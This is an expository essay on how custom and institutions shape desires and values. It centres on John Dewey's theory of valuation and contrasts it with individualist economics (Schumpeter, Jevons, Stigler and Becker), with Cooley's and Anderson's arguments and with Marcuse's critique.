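# How culture and institutions shape desires and values, and what theories of isolated individuals leave out

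## The claim and the view it opposes

Much of the difference in what people want follows the societies in which they grew up. Philosophers, economists, sociologists and psychologists all study how customs and institutions shape desires and values. The question matters because many theories of value start from what each person happens to want, without explaining where those wants came from. Late nineteenth-century economists built their theory of prices on that starting point, and many accounts of welfare still begin there. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952), a leading critic of this approach, argued that custom gives desires their content, so a theory that considers each person in isolation leaves out both what forms their desires and what could change them.

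An eighteen-year-old student wants a university degree in chemistry. Some of what she wants would make sense almost anywhere. She wants to know why things burn, and she wants her parents to think well of her. The rest depends on arrangements she did not make. Employers in her country ask for degrees, so a degree leads to an income. Her parents' friends rank families partly by where the children study. The state decides which institutions may award degrees, and those institutions decide what a student must do to earn one. Without universities, she could still be curious about why things burn, but there would be no degree for her to want.

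A *desire* is a tendency to act towards an outcome the person has in mind, as when the student fills in application forms. A *preference* is a ranking of one option over another, which she may state or show by choosing, as when she picks chemistry over law. A *value* is a standard that a person or group uses to judge what is worth wanting or doing. If she holds that learning matters more than comfort, she may think less of her own wish for an easier course. Dewey's term *valuation* covers both holding something dear and judging whether it deserves this. A *custom* is a habit that a group shares and passes on to new members, such as going to university straight from school. An *institution* is a lasting set of rules, roles and practices, such as a university, a market, a court or marriage.

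### Taking desires as given

Dewey's target was the *individualist theory of valuation*, which treats individuals' desires as given facts and builds value from them. Its defenders argue, with good reason, that the student's own choices are the best evidence of what is good for her. She knows how much debt frightens her and how long she can work in a laboratory without getting bored. No official knows either, and she is the one who will live with the result. The defenders accept that she can be wrong, but claim that anyone who stepped in to correct her would be wrong more often.

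The English economist W. S. Jevons went further, holding that every mind is closed to every other, so nobody can weigh one person's feelings against another's. The American economist Benjamin Anderson (1911) quotes him at length on this in *Social Value*. Taken literally, Jevons's claim weakens the individualist's position, because if minds are that closed, nobody can check that people judge their own good well.

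Another argument for restraint is that anyone who discounts a desire because custom produced it must apply some other standard, usually their own. An official who dismisses a villager's wish for a large wedding as mere custom, and spends the money on a clinic, is still deciding by custom, but by his ministry's instead of the villager's.

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter (1909), in *On the Concept of Social Value*, stated the economists' version with unusual care. He argued that only individuals can feel wants, because society has no brain or nerves. He accepted that people want things for others as well as themselves, and want some things, like battleships, only for the community's sake. He also accepted that people look to their neighbours for guidance about what to want, as they do in fashion, and he expected the study of such influences to yield valuable results. But he placed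 these influences outside the theory of prices. He wrote of individual demand curves, which show how much a person would buy at each price, that "social influences form them, but for us they are data."

That is a fair answer for a theory of prices, which only requires people's wants to stay the same while prices settle. But a theory of what is good for people, if it treats their choices as evidence, also requires that whatever produced the desires behind those choices did not make the choices unreliable evidence. Schumpeter, who called his question purely methodological, did not argue for that.

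### Four claims

Critics of the individualist view tend to run together four claims, which call for different kinds of evidence.

The *causal claim* is that culture causes people to desire particular things. The American sociologist Charles Cooley (1918) gave the example of breakfast cereals in *Social Process*. Americans of all classes spent vast sums on them, and he thought advertising had largely created the demand. To test such a claim, a researcher has to find or arrange a case in which advertising, law or schooling reaches some people but not others who are otherwise alike. A difference between two countries is weak evidence alone, since countries also differ in income and climate, and people move to places that suit them.

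The *explanatory claim* is that nobody can explain valuation without institutions. Poor families in Cooley's day spent so much on funerals that a special branch of insurance existed to meet the cost. Cooley explained this convention by its history, which he traced back to prehistoric society. Grief does not account for the spending, since the rich grieve as well, and Cooley reported that the convention had lost most of its force among the educated classes. The test of the explanatory claim is whether an account that uses only income, prices and general psychology predicts who spends what as well as an account that adds class and custom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*, the French sociologist Émile Durkheim made a stronger claim in 1895, that the cause of a social fact lies in earlier social facts and not in the states of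 individual minds. Under the explanatory claim, those states can be part of the explanation but are not enough on their own.

The *constitutive claim* is that some desires cannot exist without particular institutions. The desire for a degree is one example. Another is the wish to be paid a fair market price, because money values, as Cooley observed, exist only where there is a developed system of exchange, something that people recognise as money, and an active market. Making a desire possible is different from causing it. Universities make the desire for a degree possible, but plenty of people live next door to one without wanting to attend. Most of the evidence for the claim is conceptual and comes from working out what the desire is for. History helps a little by showing whether people without the institution had a similar desire. An individualist will reply that the student really wants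 income and esteem, and wants the degree only as a means to them. A defender of the constitutive claim therefore has to show that the desire for the degree is more than a desire for income and esteem.

The *normative claim* is that we should appraise desires formed by culture before giving them weight. Suppose the student has a cousin in a town where no woman has ever gone to university, and the cousin says she does not want to go. Does her answer settle whether she should have had the chance? That depends partly on facts, such as whether she knew what a degree involves and whether she would say the same after a year among women who had one. But surveys and experiments cannot settle how much weight her answer deserves without a moral argument.

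People can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Schumpeter, for example, accepted the causal claim and kept his theory. The causal claim also does not establish the normative one by itself. A family that teaches its children honesty produces a desire by custom, and few people would think the desire worse for that reason. People can also have good reason to question a desire that owes little to culture, such as a craving for salt in a patient with high blood pressure.

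### Two individualisms

*Metaphysical individualism* is the assumption that persons, with their desires, are complete apart from their social relations. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes illustrated it when he proposed considering men as if they had sprung from the earth like mushrooms and grown to full maturity without any engagement to each other. *Methodological individualism* is the rule that we should explain social events through the actions and attitudes of individuals.

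In the 2009 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, Joseph Heath traces the rule to the German sociologist Max Weber and the phrase "methodological individualism" to Schumpeter, who first used it in English in his 1909 article on social value. Weber's reason for the rule was that a social scientist can understand an action by grasping the motive behind it, and only individuals have motives. Friedrich Hayek illustrates this kind of explanation with a path through a wood. One walker takes the easiest way through and tramples it slightly, which makes it a little easier for the next. After enough walkers, there is a path that nobody planned. This explains the path entirely by individual choices, without assuming anything about why the walkers want to cross the wood. They could all be on their way to church. Heath points out that the rule doesn't restrict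 the content of people's motives, so someone who follows it can still hold that human psychology is entirely social.

Later writers blurred this. Karl Popper kept the rule but dropped Weber's reason for it, because he thought that the natural and social sciences use the same method. His student J. W. N. Watkins then restated the doctrine as saying that the ultimate constituents of the social world are individual people, which sounds like a claim about what exists. Steven Lukes (1968), in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, called it a truism. He was surely right, since everyone agrees that a society consists of people. But nothing about desires follows from it, and it does not show that people were fully formed before they joined society.

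It is debatable how many economists ever held the metaphysical view. Heath counts Carl Menger and Ludwig von Mises, two leaders of the Austrian school, as pure atomists, his term for people who think as Hobbes did. But Mises wrote in *Socialism* that a thinking man "is inconceivable as a solitary individual" and that reason and society developed together. Bulle and Di Iorio, in *The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism*, likewise object to readings on which the tradition of Menger and Weber excludes social and institutional factors. So a critic who shows that desires have social origins has refuted the metaphysical assumption but not the methodological rule. To challenge an economist who accepts the social origins, the critic has to show that leaving them out leads to wrong answers.

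### Anderson and Cooley

In American economics, the argument began as a dispute about prices. John Bates Clark proposed that the value of a good equals its marginal utility to society, meaning the satisfaction that one more unit brings to society as a whole. He treated society as a single organism. *The "Social Value" Debate* (Fiorito, 2023) recounts how quickly the idea spread through the textbooks. Schumpeter, who took the individualist side, objected that prices depend on who owns what, so they would express the wants of society as a whole only if society owned everything and consulted everyone equally.

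Anderson, whose book was a doctoral dissertation that Dewey read in draft, agreed that "social marginal utility" had no clear meaning, but he also criticized the individualists for explaining a good's value by people's desire for it. Desire affects a good's price only when the people who desire it have wealth to offer, and a poor man may want a good more intensely than the rich man who outbids him. Wealth itself consists of goods that have value, so the explanation of one good's value assumes the value of others. Explaining the value of those other goods by desire is circular for the same reason.

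An economist can reasonably reply that the prices of all goods settle together, each depending on the rest, and that this mutual dependence is not circular reasoning. Schumpeter had already described the theory as an account of this general interdependence. But prices can settle together only once it is fixed who owns what, and the reply does not explain ownership, which rests on law and morals. This is the part of Anderson's case that has held up best. The Austrian economist Friedrich von Wieser had imagined a communistic society without rich or poor, in which marginal utility alone would govern values. Anderson answered that equal shares are themselves a legal rule, which works only among people whose moral values support it. In the actual economy, a law against child labour changes the prices of the goods that children used to make, even though people want those goods as much as before.

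Anderson's book is mainly about which desires have force, and it discusses only in passing what gives them their content. He remarked that fashion and custom powerfully shape wants, so that people want food that suits the conventions of their class and houses in the current style, not raw meat and caves. But he thought this point was well known and insufficient, because a slave's wants may count for little in the market however strong they are.

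He defined value as "power in motivation", the power of an object to move people to act, which need not come with much conscious feeling. For example, a young woman planning a dinner party invites her closest friend without any emotion but agonises over the last six places. John Maurice Clark, the son of John Bates Clark, identified a weakness in applying this idea to prices, in an argument that Fiorito summarises. Whiskey moves prohibitionists to spend a great deal of time and money fighting it, but their efforts don't affect its price until they get a law passed, and even then the price may rise.

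Cooley took up the question that Anderson had treated only briefly. He wrote that valuation needs an organism, a situation and an object. A man with a nail to drive and no hammer assesses the hammer-value of everything within reach and picks up the monkey-wrench. The organism can also be a church or an art form with its own history, whose standards no one can deduce from human nature. Cooley therefore distinguished human-nature values from institutional ones, though he admitted that the line between them is not sharp. Society has almost no influence on the taste for salt but a great deal on the taste for poetry. Loyalty and courage come fairly directly from human nature, unlike the obligation to attend church on Sunday. He counted "university values" as institutional.

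Cooley saw the market as an institution in the same sense as the church. He argued that people learn what to want partly from the prices they see others pay, whereas economists treated the market as a device for adding up what individuals already wanted. He said that explaining prices by adding up individual demands is like explaining fashion by adding up individual ideas about dress, which is true at a given instant but superficial. The rich have more influence than their spending alone would give them, because others copy them. Cooley had seen clerks mortgage their houses to buy automobiles, for example. He also acknowledged that some people break with the pattern and sometimes change it.

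With the phrase "true at a given instant," Cooley granted Schumpeter nearly everything he had asked for. The two men differ over longer-term questions, such as why demand has the shape it has and whether anyone could improve it. Cooley made shrewd observations about these questions but had no measurements. The examples of cereals and funerals fit his account, but he did not test it against any other. He advised critics of the market to take as large a view of the institution as possible, find where it fails to function adequately in the general life, and press for changes there. He did not say in that discussion what adequate functioning is, and two people with different upbringings might well disagree about it.

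## Dewey's argument that custom gives desires their content

Cooley's examples were adults who already wanted breakfast cereals, costly funerals and automobiles. Dewey started with a newborn baby and tried to show how a group's customs become the desires of an individual member. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he described the mind as a system of beliefs, desires and purposes "formed in the interaction of biological aptitudes with a social environment." In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he used this psychology to argue that people can reason about what to value and check their conclusions against experience.

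Dewey held that babies begin with impulses that have no particular aim. Other people's responses give those impulses a direction, and habits, most of them shared, maintain it. A person forms a desire in the full sense when a habit stops working and she has to think about what to do. Her conclusions can then change what she cares about.

### The infant's cry

Dewey used the word *impulse* to mean a primitive tendency to move. A baby turns her eyes towards faces, spits out bitter food and kicks at nothing. She does none of this for a purpose. A newborn who sucks gets milk and stops being hungry, but she does not suck in order to get milk, because she does not yet know that milk will follow.

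The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains what Dewey gained by starting with impulses instead of desires. Conventional psychology held that people act because they lack something and come to rest once they have it. Dewey objected that children are constantly in motion even when they aren't trying to get anything. He thought psychologists had to explain the direction a child's activity takes, since the activity itself needs no special cause. Starting with impulses also let him treat the sources of conduct as plastic. A desire is defined by its object, so a wish for anything other than milk is a different wish from the wish for milk, but an impulse has no built-in object. A small child's restless energy can go into dancing or fighting, depending on who is around her and what they encourage.

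A hungry baby at first cries with no purpose, and somebody feeds her. After this has happened often enough, she notices that feeding follows crying, and one day she cries because she expects it to bring food. Her hunger and the sound of her cry may be the same as a month earlier, but she now uses crying as a means to get food. Dewey counted this as her first desire. She now has an *end-in-view*, a foreseen result that guides what she does and that she can revise along the way.

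The people around a young child affect what she comes to want. Parents who answer every cry alike teach her that crying works for anything, and her desires multiply without regard for anyone else's interests. Parents who answer only some cries change how she uses crying. They also change her ends, because she learns to want things within limits other people set.

Dewey offered this as something anyone could observe, and anyone can see that babies learn what crying brings. His claim about spoiled children is less certain, because a demanding baby may wear her parents down until they respond to everything, in which case her temperament has caused the parenting. But his argument does not depend on that claim. Crying brings food only because someone responds, so a baby whom nobody answered could never have formed the desire to bring food by crying.

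Dewey made the same argument about anger. An animal's anger has a settled use in attack or defense, but a child's anger has no settled meaning until other people respond to it, and their response can turn it into sulking, a wish for revenge or indignation at an injustice. He therefore distrusted lists of separate human instincts, such as instincts to acquire things or seek power. He thought the people who drew up these lists were attributing to newborns motives that a particular society had produced.

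Dewey thought that custom gives desires their content within limits set by biology. In the book's introduction he criticised reformers who regard human nature as purely malleable, as well as those who expect institutions to improve once everyone has purified their own heart. He argued that people can follow a rule only if it appeals to something already in them. The baby who spits out bitter food may grow up to love black coffee, but no custom will teach her to do without eating. Dewey gave no measure of how wide these limits are.

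### From hunger to a taste for certain foods

Dewey used the word *habit* broadly, to cover skills, tastes and ways of thinking as well as routines, and he held that the most important habits are customs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with food. A child just starting on solids may be willing to eat nearly anything, but every society treats only some of the edible things around it as food. It keeps certain dishes for birthdays, guests or sacrifice, and feeds other things to animals. After a few years in that society, the child's hunger has become a taste for particular foods on particular occasions, and she may be horrified by a meat that children in another country enjoy.

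Her disgust is as quick as a reflex, and she feels it without consulting any rule. A want can feel immediate and personal and still have a long social history, so the feeling is poor evidence of where the want came from. This is a problem for any theory of value that takes strong, spontaneous wants as its natural starting point.

The example also separates what biology contributes to desire from what custom contributes. Hunger brings the child to the table but doesn't make her want a birthday cake, and nobody could want one in a society that paid no attention to birthdays. An individualist may answer, as with the university degree, that she really wants something sweet and the company of her friends. That answer is somewhat plausible for the cake, but less so for her disgust at the forbidden meat, which may be as nourishing as the meat she eats and which she has no biological reason to reject.

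Customs themselves came from people trying to get what they wanted, which may make this account seem circular. Every society has had to find food and shelter, settle quarrels, and mark births and deaths. A group might have given up a certain food because a flood came after they ate it and they decided that the gods were angry. But any particular child is born into customs that already exist, and the adults who keep them up learned them as children in the same way. This account is compatible with methodological individualism, since individuals perform every step, much as individual walkers make Hayek's path.

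The group may forget the flood and still avoid the food. Dewey thought this was typical of habits, because they work without a person's attention. This makes them useful, since someone who has learned to cook or drive can think about other things while doing it. But a habit can also outlast its reasons and keep producing results nobody intended. Dewey called it magical thinking to expect a person to drop a habit just by resolving to, without knowing what keeps it going. People are also attached to their customs, and they hear from childhood that the customs are right.

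This gave Dewey an unusual view of the saying that human nature never changes. He agreed that societies resist change but attributed the resistance to habits, not impulses. He treated war and economic systems as social institutions that draw on several impulses, which could find other outlets. He placed his hopes in schools because children's impulses have not yet set into habits. His argument would fail if the impulses behind war were much less flexible than he supposed, and he had no way to measure their flexibility.

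### When a habit stops working

People sometimes question their customs, which they would never do if habits formed them completely. Dewey's explanation is that habits get blocked. The usual means may run out, circumstances may change so that the old way of acting does harm, or people with different customs may have to live together and find that they cannot all carry on as before. Dewey had seen this last situation on a large scale, as millions of immigrants arrived in American cities.

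When a habit is blocked, a person has to deliberate. She imagines possible courses of action and the likely results of each, and notices how she responds. McDonald, a commentator on Dewey, stresses that valuation in this sense begins only when something is missing or under threat. A man who has always had clean water prizes it every time he drinks, though he may never have asked himself what it is worth.

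Dewey called the two sides of valuation prizing and appraising, a distinction he had already drawn in the chapter *Educational Values* of an earlier work on education. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with ice cream. A child who sees a cone and shouts "goody!" is prizing it. If she remarks that she likes ice cream, she reports a fact about herself but does not yet appraise the ice cream. She appraises it only when she asks whether she ought to have it.

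Suppose that as an adult she starts getting stomach aches from ice cream because she cannot digest lactose. Her habit of eating it no longer works. She could give it up, take pills, or look for ice cream without lactose. She decides that pills would be a bother, tries lactose-free ice cream, finds that it tastes just as good, and buys it from then on. Her unexamined liking has become a desire in Dewey's full sense, a plan of action that she has adopted for reasons. With more experience she might become a connoisseur, whose taste Dewey described as "liking for a reason."

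The philosopher Jennifer Welchman thinks the difference between the two stages is central to Dewey's position. On her reading, Dewey argued that the many philosophers who supposed that people's passions give them their values had confused the causes of an action with reasons for it. The craving for ice cream explains why the woman goes to the freezer, but it does not show that she has good reason to go. She can ask whether she does even while the craving lasts.

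If upbringing has formed a person's likings, then calling them given only means that nobody has examined them yet. But Dewey's own remarks about willpower suggest that examining them may not be enough to change them. The woman may judge that ordinary ice cream is bad for her and still eat it at midnight. Appraisal can't change what she prizes unless her habit also changes, which might require her to stop keeping ice cream in the house. Santarelli, in *Dewey's Anthropology of Interests*, reports that scholars have often found *Theory of Valuation* too intellectual on this point, as though a correct judgement were enough to change what a person likes. He replies that Dewey's earlier book *The Quest for Certainty* describes how a person's enjoyment deepens as she comes to understand what makes a thing worth enjoying. This answers only part of the complaint, because it fits the connoisseur better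 than the woman, who understands that the ice cream is bad for her and eats it anyway.

Dewey also held that experience can test an appraisal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the content of a value judgement roughly as "try it, you'll like it." The woman predicts that she will be content with the lactose-free kind, and she can be wrong. Eames (1961), in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*, examined how the immediate liking is supposed to relate to the judgement. If the liking is a bare reaction, it is hard to see how it could support a conclusion about worth. If it already includes a judgement, that judgement needs a test too. Dewey could accept the second option and say that every test, as in the sciences, relies on other judgements that nobody is currently questioning.

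Dewey's account of how desires form makes another problem harder to solve. If people's likings are as malleable as he said, trying something may produce the liking that was supposed to confirm its value. A boy who joins a gang may come to enjoy frightening people and then report that the experiment went well. Dewey asked people to consider the widest consequences for everyone, which would include the people the boy frightens. But he must then explain why their reactions should matter to the boy.

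### Why means and ends determine each other

Dewey thought that many theories of value misdescribe both reasoning and people's ends. These theories take what people want as settled and treat reasoning as a search for the most efficient way to get it. They follow the order of everyday speech, in which a person first has an end and then looks for means to it.

The woman with the stomach ache wants to eat ice cream, but this end is less clear than it first seems. Eating ordinary ice cream has several results for her, including the taste, the expense and two hours of pain, and when she names the taste as her end, she leaves the others aside. She can't tell whether the taste is worth pursuing until she considers what comes with it, which depends on how she proposes to get it. Her original end leads her to consider the pills and the other kind of ice cream, and what she learns about them changes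 that end.

What she achieves will also be a means to something later. If she eats the lactose-free kind for a year, she may lose her liking for the other, and her next decision will start from her changed taste. Dewey therefore treated every end as provisional. An end-in-view is part of how a person organises what she is doing now, just as people who were already shooting set up targets to give their shooting direction.

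The relation also holds in reverse, because people use a means better when they have enjoyed it for its own sake. In *Educational Values*, Dewey argued that arithmetic, like poetry, should at some time be enjoyed for its own sake. Pupils who have never enjoyed it this way will get less use from it as a tool.

An economist has a good reply to the argument about ice cream, which is that the woman can rank complete outcomes instead of single objects. Ordinary ice cream with pain, ordinary ice cream with pills, lactose-free ice cream and no ice cream are then four separate options. Her ranking already takes into account the drawbacks of each means, so she only has to work out which is the highest-ranked option she can get. The economist here accepts much of what Dewey said, giving up the idea that the woman can value the taste apart from how she gets it, but still assumes that her ranking existed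 before she began to think.

Dewey denied that as well. In his view, she had no attitude to the lactose-free kind before she tasted it, and she formed one by tasting. The economist can say that she already had the taste and was only uncertain about it. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour for one purchase, but they predict different behaviour over longer periods if what she likes depends on what she has been eating. To keep her ranking fixed, a theorist then has to assume that she also has preferences about which tastes to acquire, and it is doubtful that people have many of those. So the argument is strong against theories that evaluate ends without their means, but its strength against a theory of complete rankings depends on an empirical question, whether people discover their rankings or make them.

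### Pleasure as the single end

Hedonism fixes the end more firmly than any other theory. Ethical hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and psychological hedonism is the view that pleasure is all anyone wants. On either view, custom could affect only the means to pleasure, such as whether a society teaches its children to enjoy poetry or hunting.

Dewey objected first to the hedonists' view that pleasure is an isolated feeling that a person passively receives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought philosophers had invented this feeling to suit their theories. Someone enjoying an ice cream cone rolls the ice cream on her tongue, bites the wafer and notices the textures. These activities are part of the pleasure, and without them no separate sensation remains. If he was right, eating a cone and reading a poem don't provide different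 amounts of the same feeling.

Dewey also criticised the advice to decide by adding up future pleasures and pains. He compared it to a merchant's calculation of profit and loss, which works because the merchant has already decided that his aim is to make money. How much someone will enjoy a thing depends on her mood and circumstances at the time and on the sort of person she will be by then, which are among the hardest things to predict. A student choosing between chemistry and law can't use her present tastes to compare the pleasures of the two careers, because either career would change those tastes. Dewey thought that anyone making a serious choice is deciding what kind of person to become.

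These are good arguments against hedonism as a method of making decisions, and against the psychological claim that people pursue only pleasure. They are weaker against the ethical claim, because a hedonist can accept that pleasures are activities, that society forms them and that nobody can forecast them accurately, and still hold that a life is good to the extent that it is pleasant. To answer this, Dewey needed to judge some pleasures to be worth more than others, and his psychology does not supply that judgement. He made it in the 1932 edition of his *Ethics*, in a passage that Santarelli quotes. Dewey wrote there that good and bad people both take satisfaction in what they do, but differ in the objects that their satisfaction depends on, which can be trivial or momentous, exclusive or inclusive.

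### What the study of valuation has to include

*Theory of Valuation* applies these ideas to philosophers who connect value with desire. Dewey agreed that the two are connected but objected that these philosophers started with desires already in place. In a sentence Santarelli quotes, Dewey writes, "Desire and interest are not given ready-made at the outset." He uses *interest* to mean a set of desires that experience has connected and ordered, such as an interest in music or in a trade. An interest need not be selfish, since a nurse's interest in her patients is as much her own as a banker's interest in his bonus.

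Dewey allowed that desires and interests start from impulse and organic appetite, but he claimed that whatever distinguishes them from raw impulse comes from contact with a cultural environment. He concluded the essay by arguing that valuation has its immediate source in biological behaviour but takes its concrete content from culture, so understanding it requires anthropology and social theory as well as the psychology of individuals. He complained that theories of value had neglected the role of "cultural conditions and institutions" in forming desires and ends. Scholars have documented his exchanges with Franz Boas and Ruth Benedict, anthropologists who compared societies.

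Dewey's argument counts against metaphysical individualism but not against the methodological rule, though it shows social scientists what their explanations may omit. An account that starts with adult desires can predict what people will do next, but it doesn't explain how a different school or law would have changed what they wanted.

Zeman, in *John Dewey's Critique of Socioeconomic Individualism*, adds that Dewey regarded individualism as a custom too, an outdated one that Americans had inherited from earlier conditions. He thought it hindered public inquiry into their new conditions. Dewey took a similar view of marginal utility, the economists' account of value that Anderson had attacked, and prepared lectures criticising it in 1913. Rick Tilman and Terry Knapp, whom Santarelli cites, say Dewey thought the doctrine made value a private matter and so put it beyond public criticism. This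 criticism does not apply to Schumpeter, who confined himself to prices. It is fairer against people who treated a theory of prices as a theory of welfare.

Dewey's conclusion is weakest on how the biological source of a desire relates to its cultural content. Santarelli points out that Dewey variously says interests organise, express, reflect or articulate impulses, which are quite different relations. If a custom only expresses an impulse, the impulse already had a direction and custom added the details, but if custom organises impulses that had no direction, it supplied most of what the person wants. The philosopher Roberta Dreon and other recent pragmatists stress that biology and culture are continuous, and deny that culture is a mere by-product of biology. That rules out the simplest reductions of culture to biology, but it doesn't settle how much custom contributes to a particular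 desire. The answer probably differs between thirst and patriotism, and finding it requires evidence about each desire.

### Privileged groups and Marcuse's objection

Dewey expected such research to change people's values as well as explain them. In *Theory of Valuation*, he considered what would happen if people traced some current values to a small group's interest in keeping its privileges, and saw that these values had narrowed what everyone else desires and can get. He thought it obvious that this knowledge would lead them to revalue the desires and ends they had treated as authoritative.

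The student who wants a chemistry degree might discover that established chemists lobbied for the degree requirement to keep rivals out. She will still want the degree, because employers still ask for it. But she may stop thinking less of technicians who don't have one, and she may vote to drop the requirement. The established chemists can learn the same history and see nothing to regret. Someone else may point out that the requirement has prevented many explosions, whatever its origin.

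So the history of a value can weaken one kind of support for it, the belief that it serves everybody, but cannot show by itself that the value is mistaken. In 1922 Dewey wrote that an oligarchy of parents, priests and chiefs had controlled morals, but he denied that they had designed moral rules for their own advantage. In his view, they had used social divisions that already existed.

Herbert Marcuse, a German philosopher who had fled the Nazis and was living in New York, reviewed the book in 1941 and argued that the revaluation was not at all obvious. He wrote that a fascist order serves a privileged few but also satisfies desires that are widespread among the people it governs. They want a strong protector, enjoy cruelty and power over a helpless enemy, and are relieved not to have to decide for themselves. Learning whose interests the order serves may not trouble them.

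Marcuse also challenged Dewey's view that a desire is reasonable if a person forms it after considering the resources available and the conditions that will decide the outcome. By that standard, Marcuse argued, the fascists' desires were frighteningly reasonable, while the few who resisted them were unreasonable, because everything in their situation counted against their success. The resisters also could not test their values by acting on them, since they would first have to win. He concluded that Dewey's confidence in revaluation rested on a preference for liberty, and for the release of each person's capacities, that Dewey had adopted before any test. Marcuse shared that preference, and he thought that freedom needed no verification and that putting it on the same level as other values was an affront.

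The argument about the resisters is easier to answer. Poor odds affect whether they are likely to win, but not whether their cause is worth winning. They had evidence about whether it was, because people had lived in freer countries and many of the resisters remembered doing so. Dewey allowed people to draw on earlier trials in similar situations, as an engineer does before building a bridge. But he made his view easy to criticize by defining reasonable desires in terms of resources and outcomes without separating the chance of success from the worth of the goal.

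A follower of Dewey who wants to criticise the desire for domination can start with the lectures Dewey gave in China in 1919 and 1920. As Santarelli reconstructs them, critics should challenge a dominant interest by appealing to another interest that it suppresses. The suppressed interest may at first be only a vague dissatisfaction among the people on the losing side, who may themselves have thought their position was natural. The critic therefore does not need a standard from outside society. Fascism suppressed the interests of millions of people, including prisoners and many of its supporters' own children. An inquiry that asked only the satisfied supporters would have left out most of the consequences.

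A follower of Dewey can also argue that inquiry requires freedom. Whether a social order gives people what they want is a question of fact, and people can check the answer only where they are free to complain and to try living differently. A government that imprisons people who complain destroys the evidence that could show it had succeeded. On this view, freedom is more than one desire competing with others, because people need it to find out whether any of their desires are worth having.

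This argument is strong for anyone who wants to know what is good, but it does not reach two kinds of people. One is the person who enjoys his power and does not want to know whether something else would be better. The other is the member of a ruling group that discusses everything freely within the group and ignores everyone else. The slave-owning citizens of ancient Athens argued freely about the good life, and nothing in the logic of inquiry required them to ask their slaves. To object to that, Dewey has to hold that everyone's experience counts, and Marcuse was right that Dewey assumed this from the start.

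It is less clear that this refutes Dewey. He never claimed to reason without values, and he could defend the premise as he defended any other, by pointing to what happens in societies that deny it. That defence will persuade people who already care at least a little about what happens to others, but he had no argument for those who don't care at all. Marcuse had no argument for them either, since he put freedom beyond verification. Dewey's version at least lets people find out that a particular form of freedom, such as freedom of contract for a child in a factory, is doing harm.

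Marcuse's objection is a stronger challenge to Dewey's optimism. The appeal to suppressed interests works only if the people who have them can put them into words and get a hearing, and Santarelli acknowledges that domination may be strong enough to keep people from even putting them into words. In *The American Evasion of Philosophy*, West judges that Marx understood better than Dewey why early industrial capitalism shut most people out of freedom and political participation, and adds that Dewey wrote from the position of a rising professional class. Dewey explained how people might revise their values once a habit had broken down and they were free to discuss it, but he said much less about what they should do when the people who benefit from the habit also control the schools.

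## Whether theory may take tastes as given

An economist can accept everything Dewey said about infants and schools and still leave the origin of wants to someone else. Albert and Hahnel's *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* quotes Milton Friedman defending this practice as a division of labour, in which psychologists study how wants form and economists work out what follows from them. Schumpeter's position is similar. Under this division, an economist who traces a difference in behaviour to a difference in taste has nothing more to say about it.

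In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes"), the University of Chicago economists George Stigler and Gary Becker (1977) proposed that tastes hardly differ between people and hardly change over time. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. They thought other economists gave up too early when they attributed differences in behaviour to taste, and should keep looking for differences in incomes or in the prices people face. Theirs is the boldest defence of taking tastes as given, because they try to explain even learned wants without any change in taste.

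### Why a music lover listens more

Stigler and Becker supposed that people use goods, time and skill to produce what they want, whereas economists usually suppose that people want the goods themselves. For example, a listener produces music appreciation from hours of listening and from what she already knows about music. Stigler and Becker called this knowledge a kind of capital, and both education and past listening add to it.

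The English economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker replied that his taste stays the same and the price falls. They meant a "shadow price", the cost to the listener of producing one more unit of appreciation:

*shadow price = hourly wage ÷ appreciation gained from one more hour − value of the listening time that this practice will save later*

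Suppose a woman could earn $20 an hour and, as a beginner, gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of listening to string quartets. Leaving aside the last term, a unit costs her $20. After two years she can follow the themes and gets two units from an hour, so a unit costs $10. She consumes more appreciation for the same reason she would eat more strawberries if their price halved. The last term lowers the price further for the young, who have more years to use what they learn.

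A listener who becomes more skilled at appreciating music will not necessarily spend more hours on it. If she used to get five units of appreciation from five hours a week, and her skill has since doubled what she gets from each hour, she will listen for seven hours if she now wants fourteen units but only four hours if she wants eight. Stigler and Becker therefore expected people to spend more and more time on a skilled pastime when demand is elastic, meaning that people want much more of something when each unit takes less time.

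Heroin works in the opposite direction. The user wants euphoria, and each dose reduces his capacity to feel it. If a dose gives him ten units at first and five some months later, each unit now costs him twice as much. He may settle for eight units, which take 1.6 doses, so he uses more of the drug and gets less euphoria. This is a fair description of tolerance, and it doesn't require his taste for euphoria to change. Stigler and Becker inferred that taxes on harmful addictions mostly make addicts poorer, without reducing their use by much.

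Stigler and Becker also concluded that a user who accurately foresaw all the consequences is better off than if somebody had stopped him. This follows because their model has only one set of tastes by which to judge him. If at forty he wishes he had never started, they can count his regret only as a sign that he misjudged the consequences at twenty.

Stigler and Becker treated custom in a similar way. Gathering information and making decisions take effort, which people save by following habits while their circumstances are fairly stable. When circumstances change permanently, the young usually adapt more than the old. Stigler and Becker said this is because older people have fewer years left to benefit from the effort of learning new ways, whereas Dewey would have pointed to their more settled habits.

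### Explaining a learned desire or renaming it

A writer in Mises Daily, a publication of the Austrian school, objected that Stigler and Becker rule out changes in taste by definition. If someone liked chocolate ice cream last year and prefers vanilla this year, most people would say her tastes have changed, but Stigler and Becker can always say that her vanilla capital has grown.

Such a stock explains nothing unless we can find out how much of it a person has without looking at what she buys. The editor who handled the article had a similar worry. In a letter printed in Freedman (2016), he told Stigler and Becker that the sections on addiction, habits and fads did not appear to yield refutable hypotheses. Stigler and Becker concede in the published article that their hypothesis is in one way trivial, since it amounts to advising economists to apply their usual logic as widely as they can.

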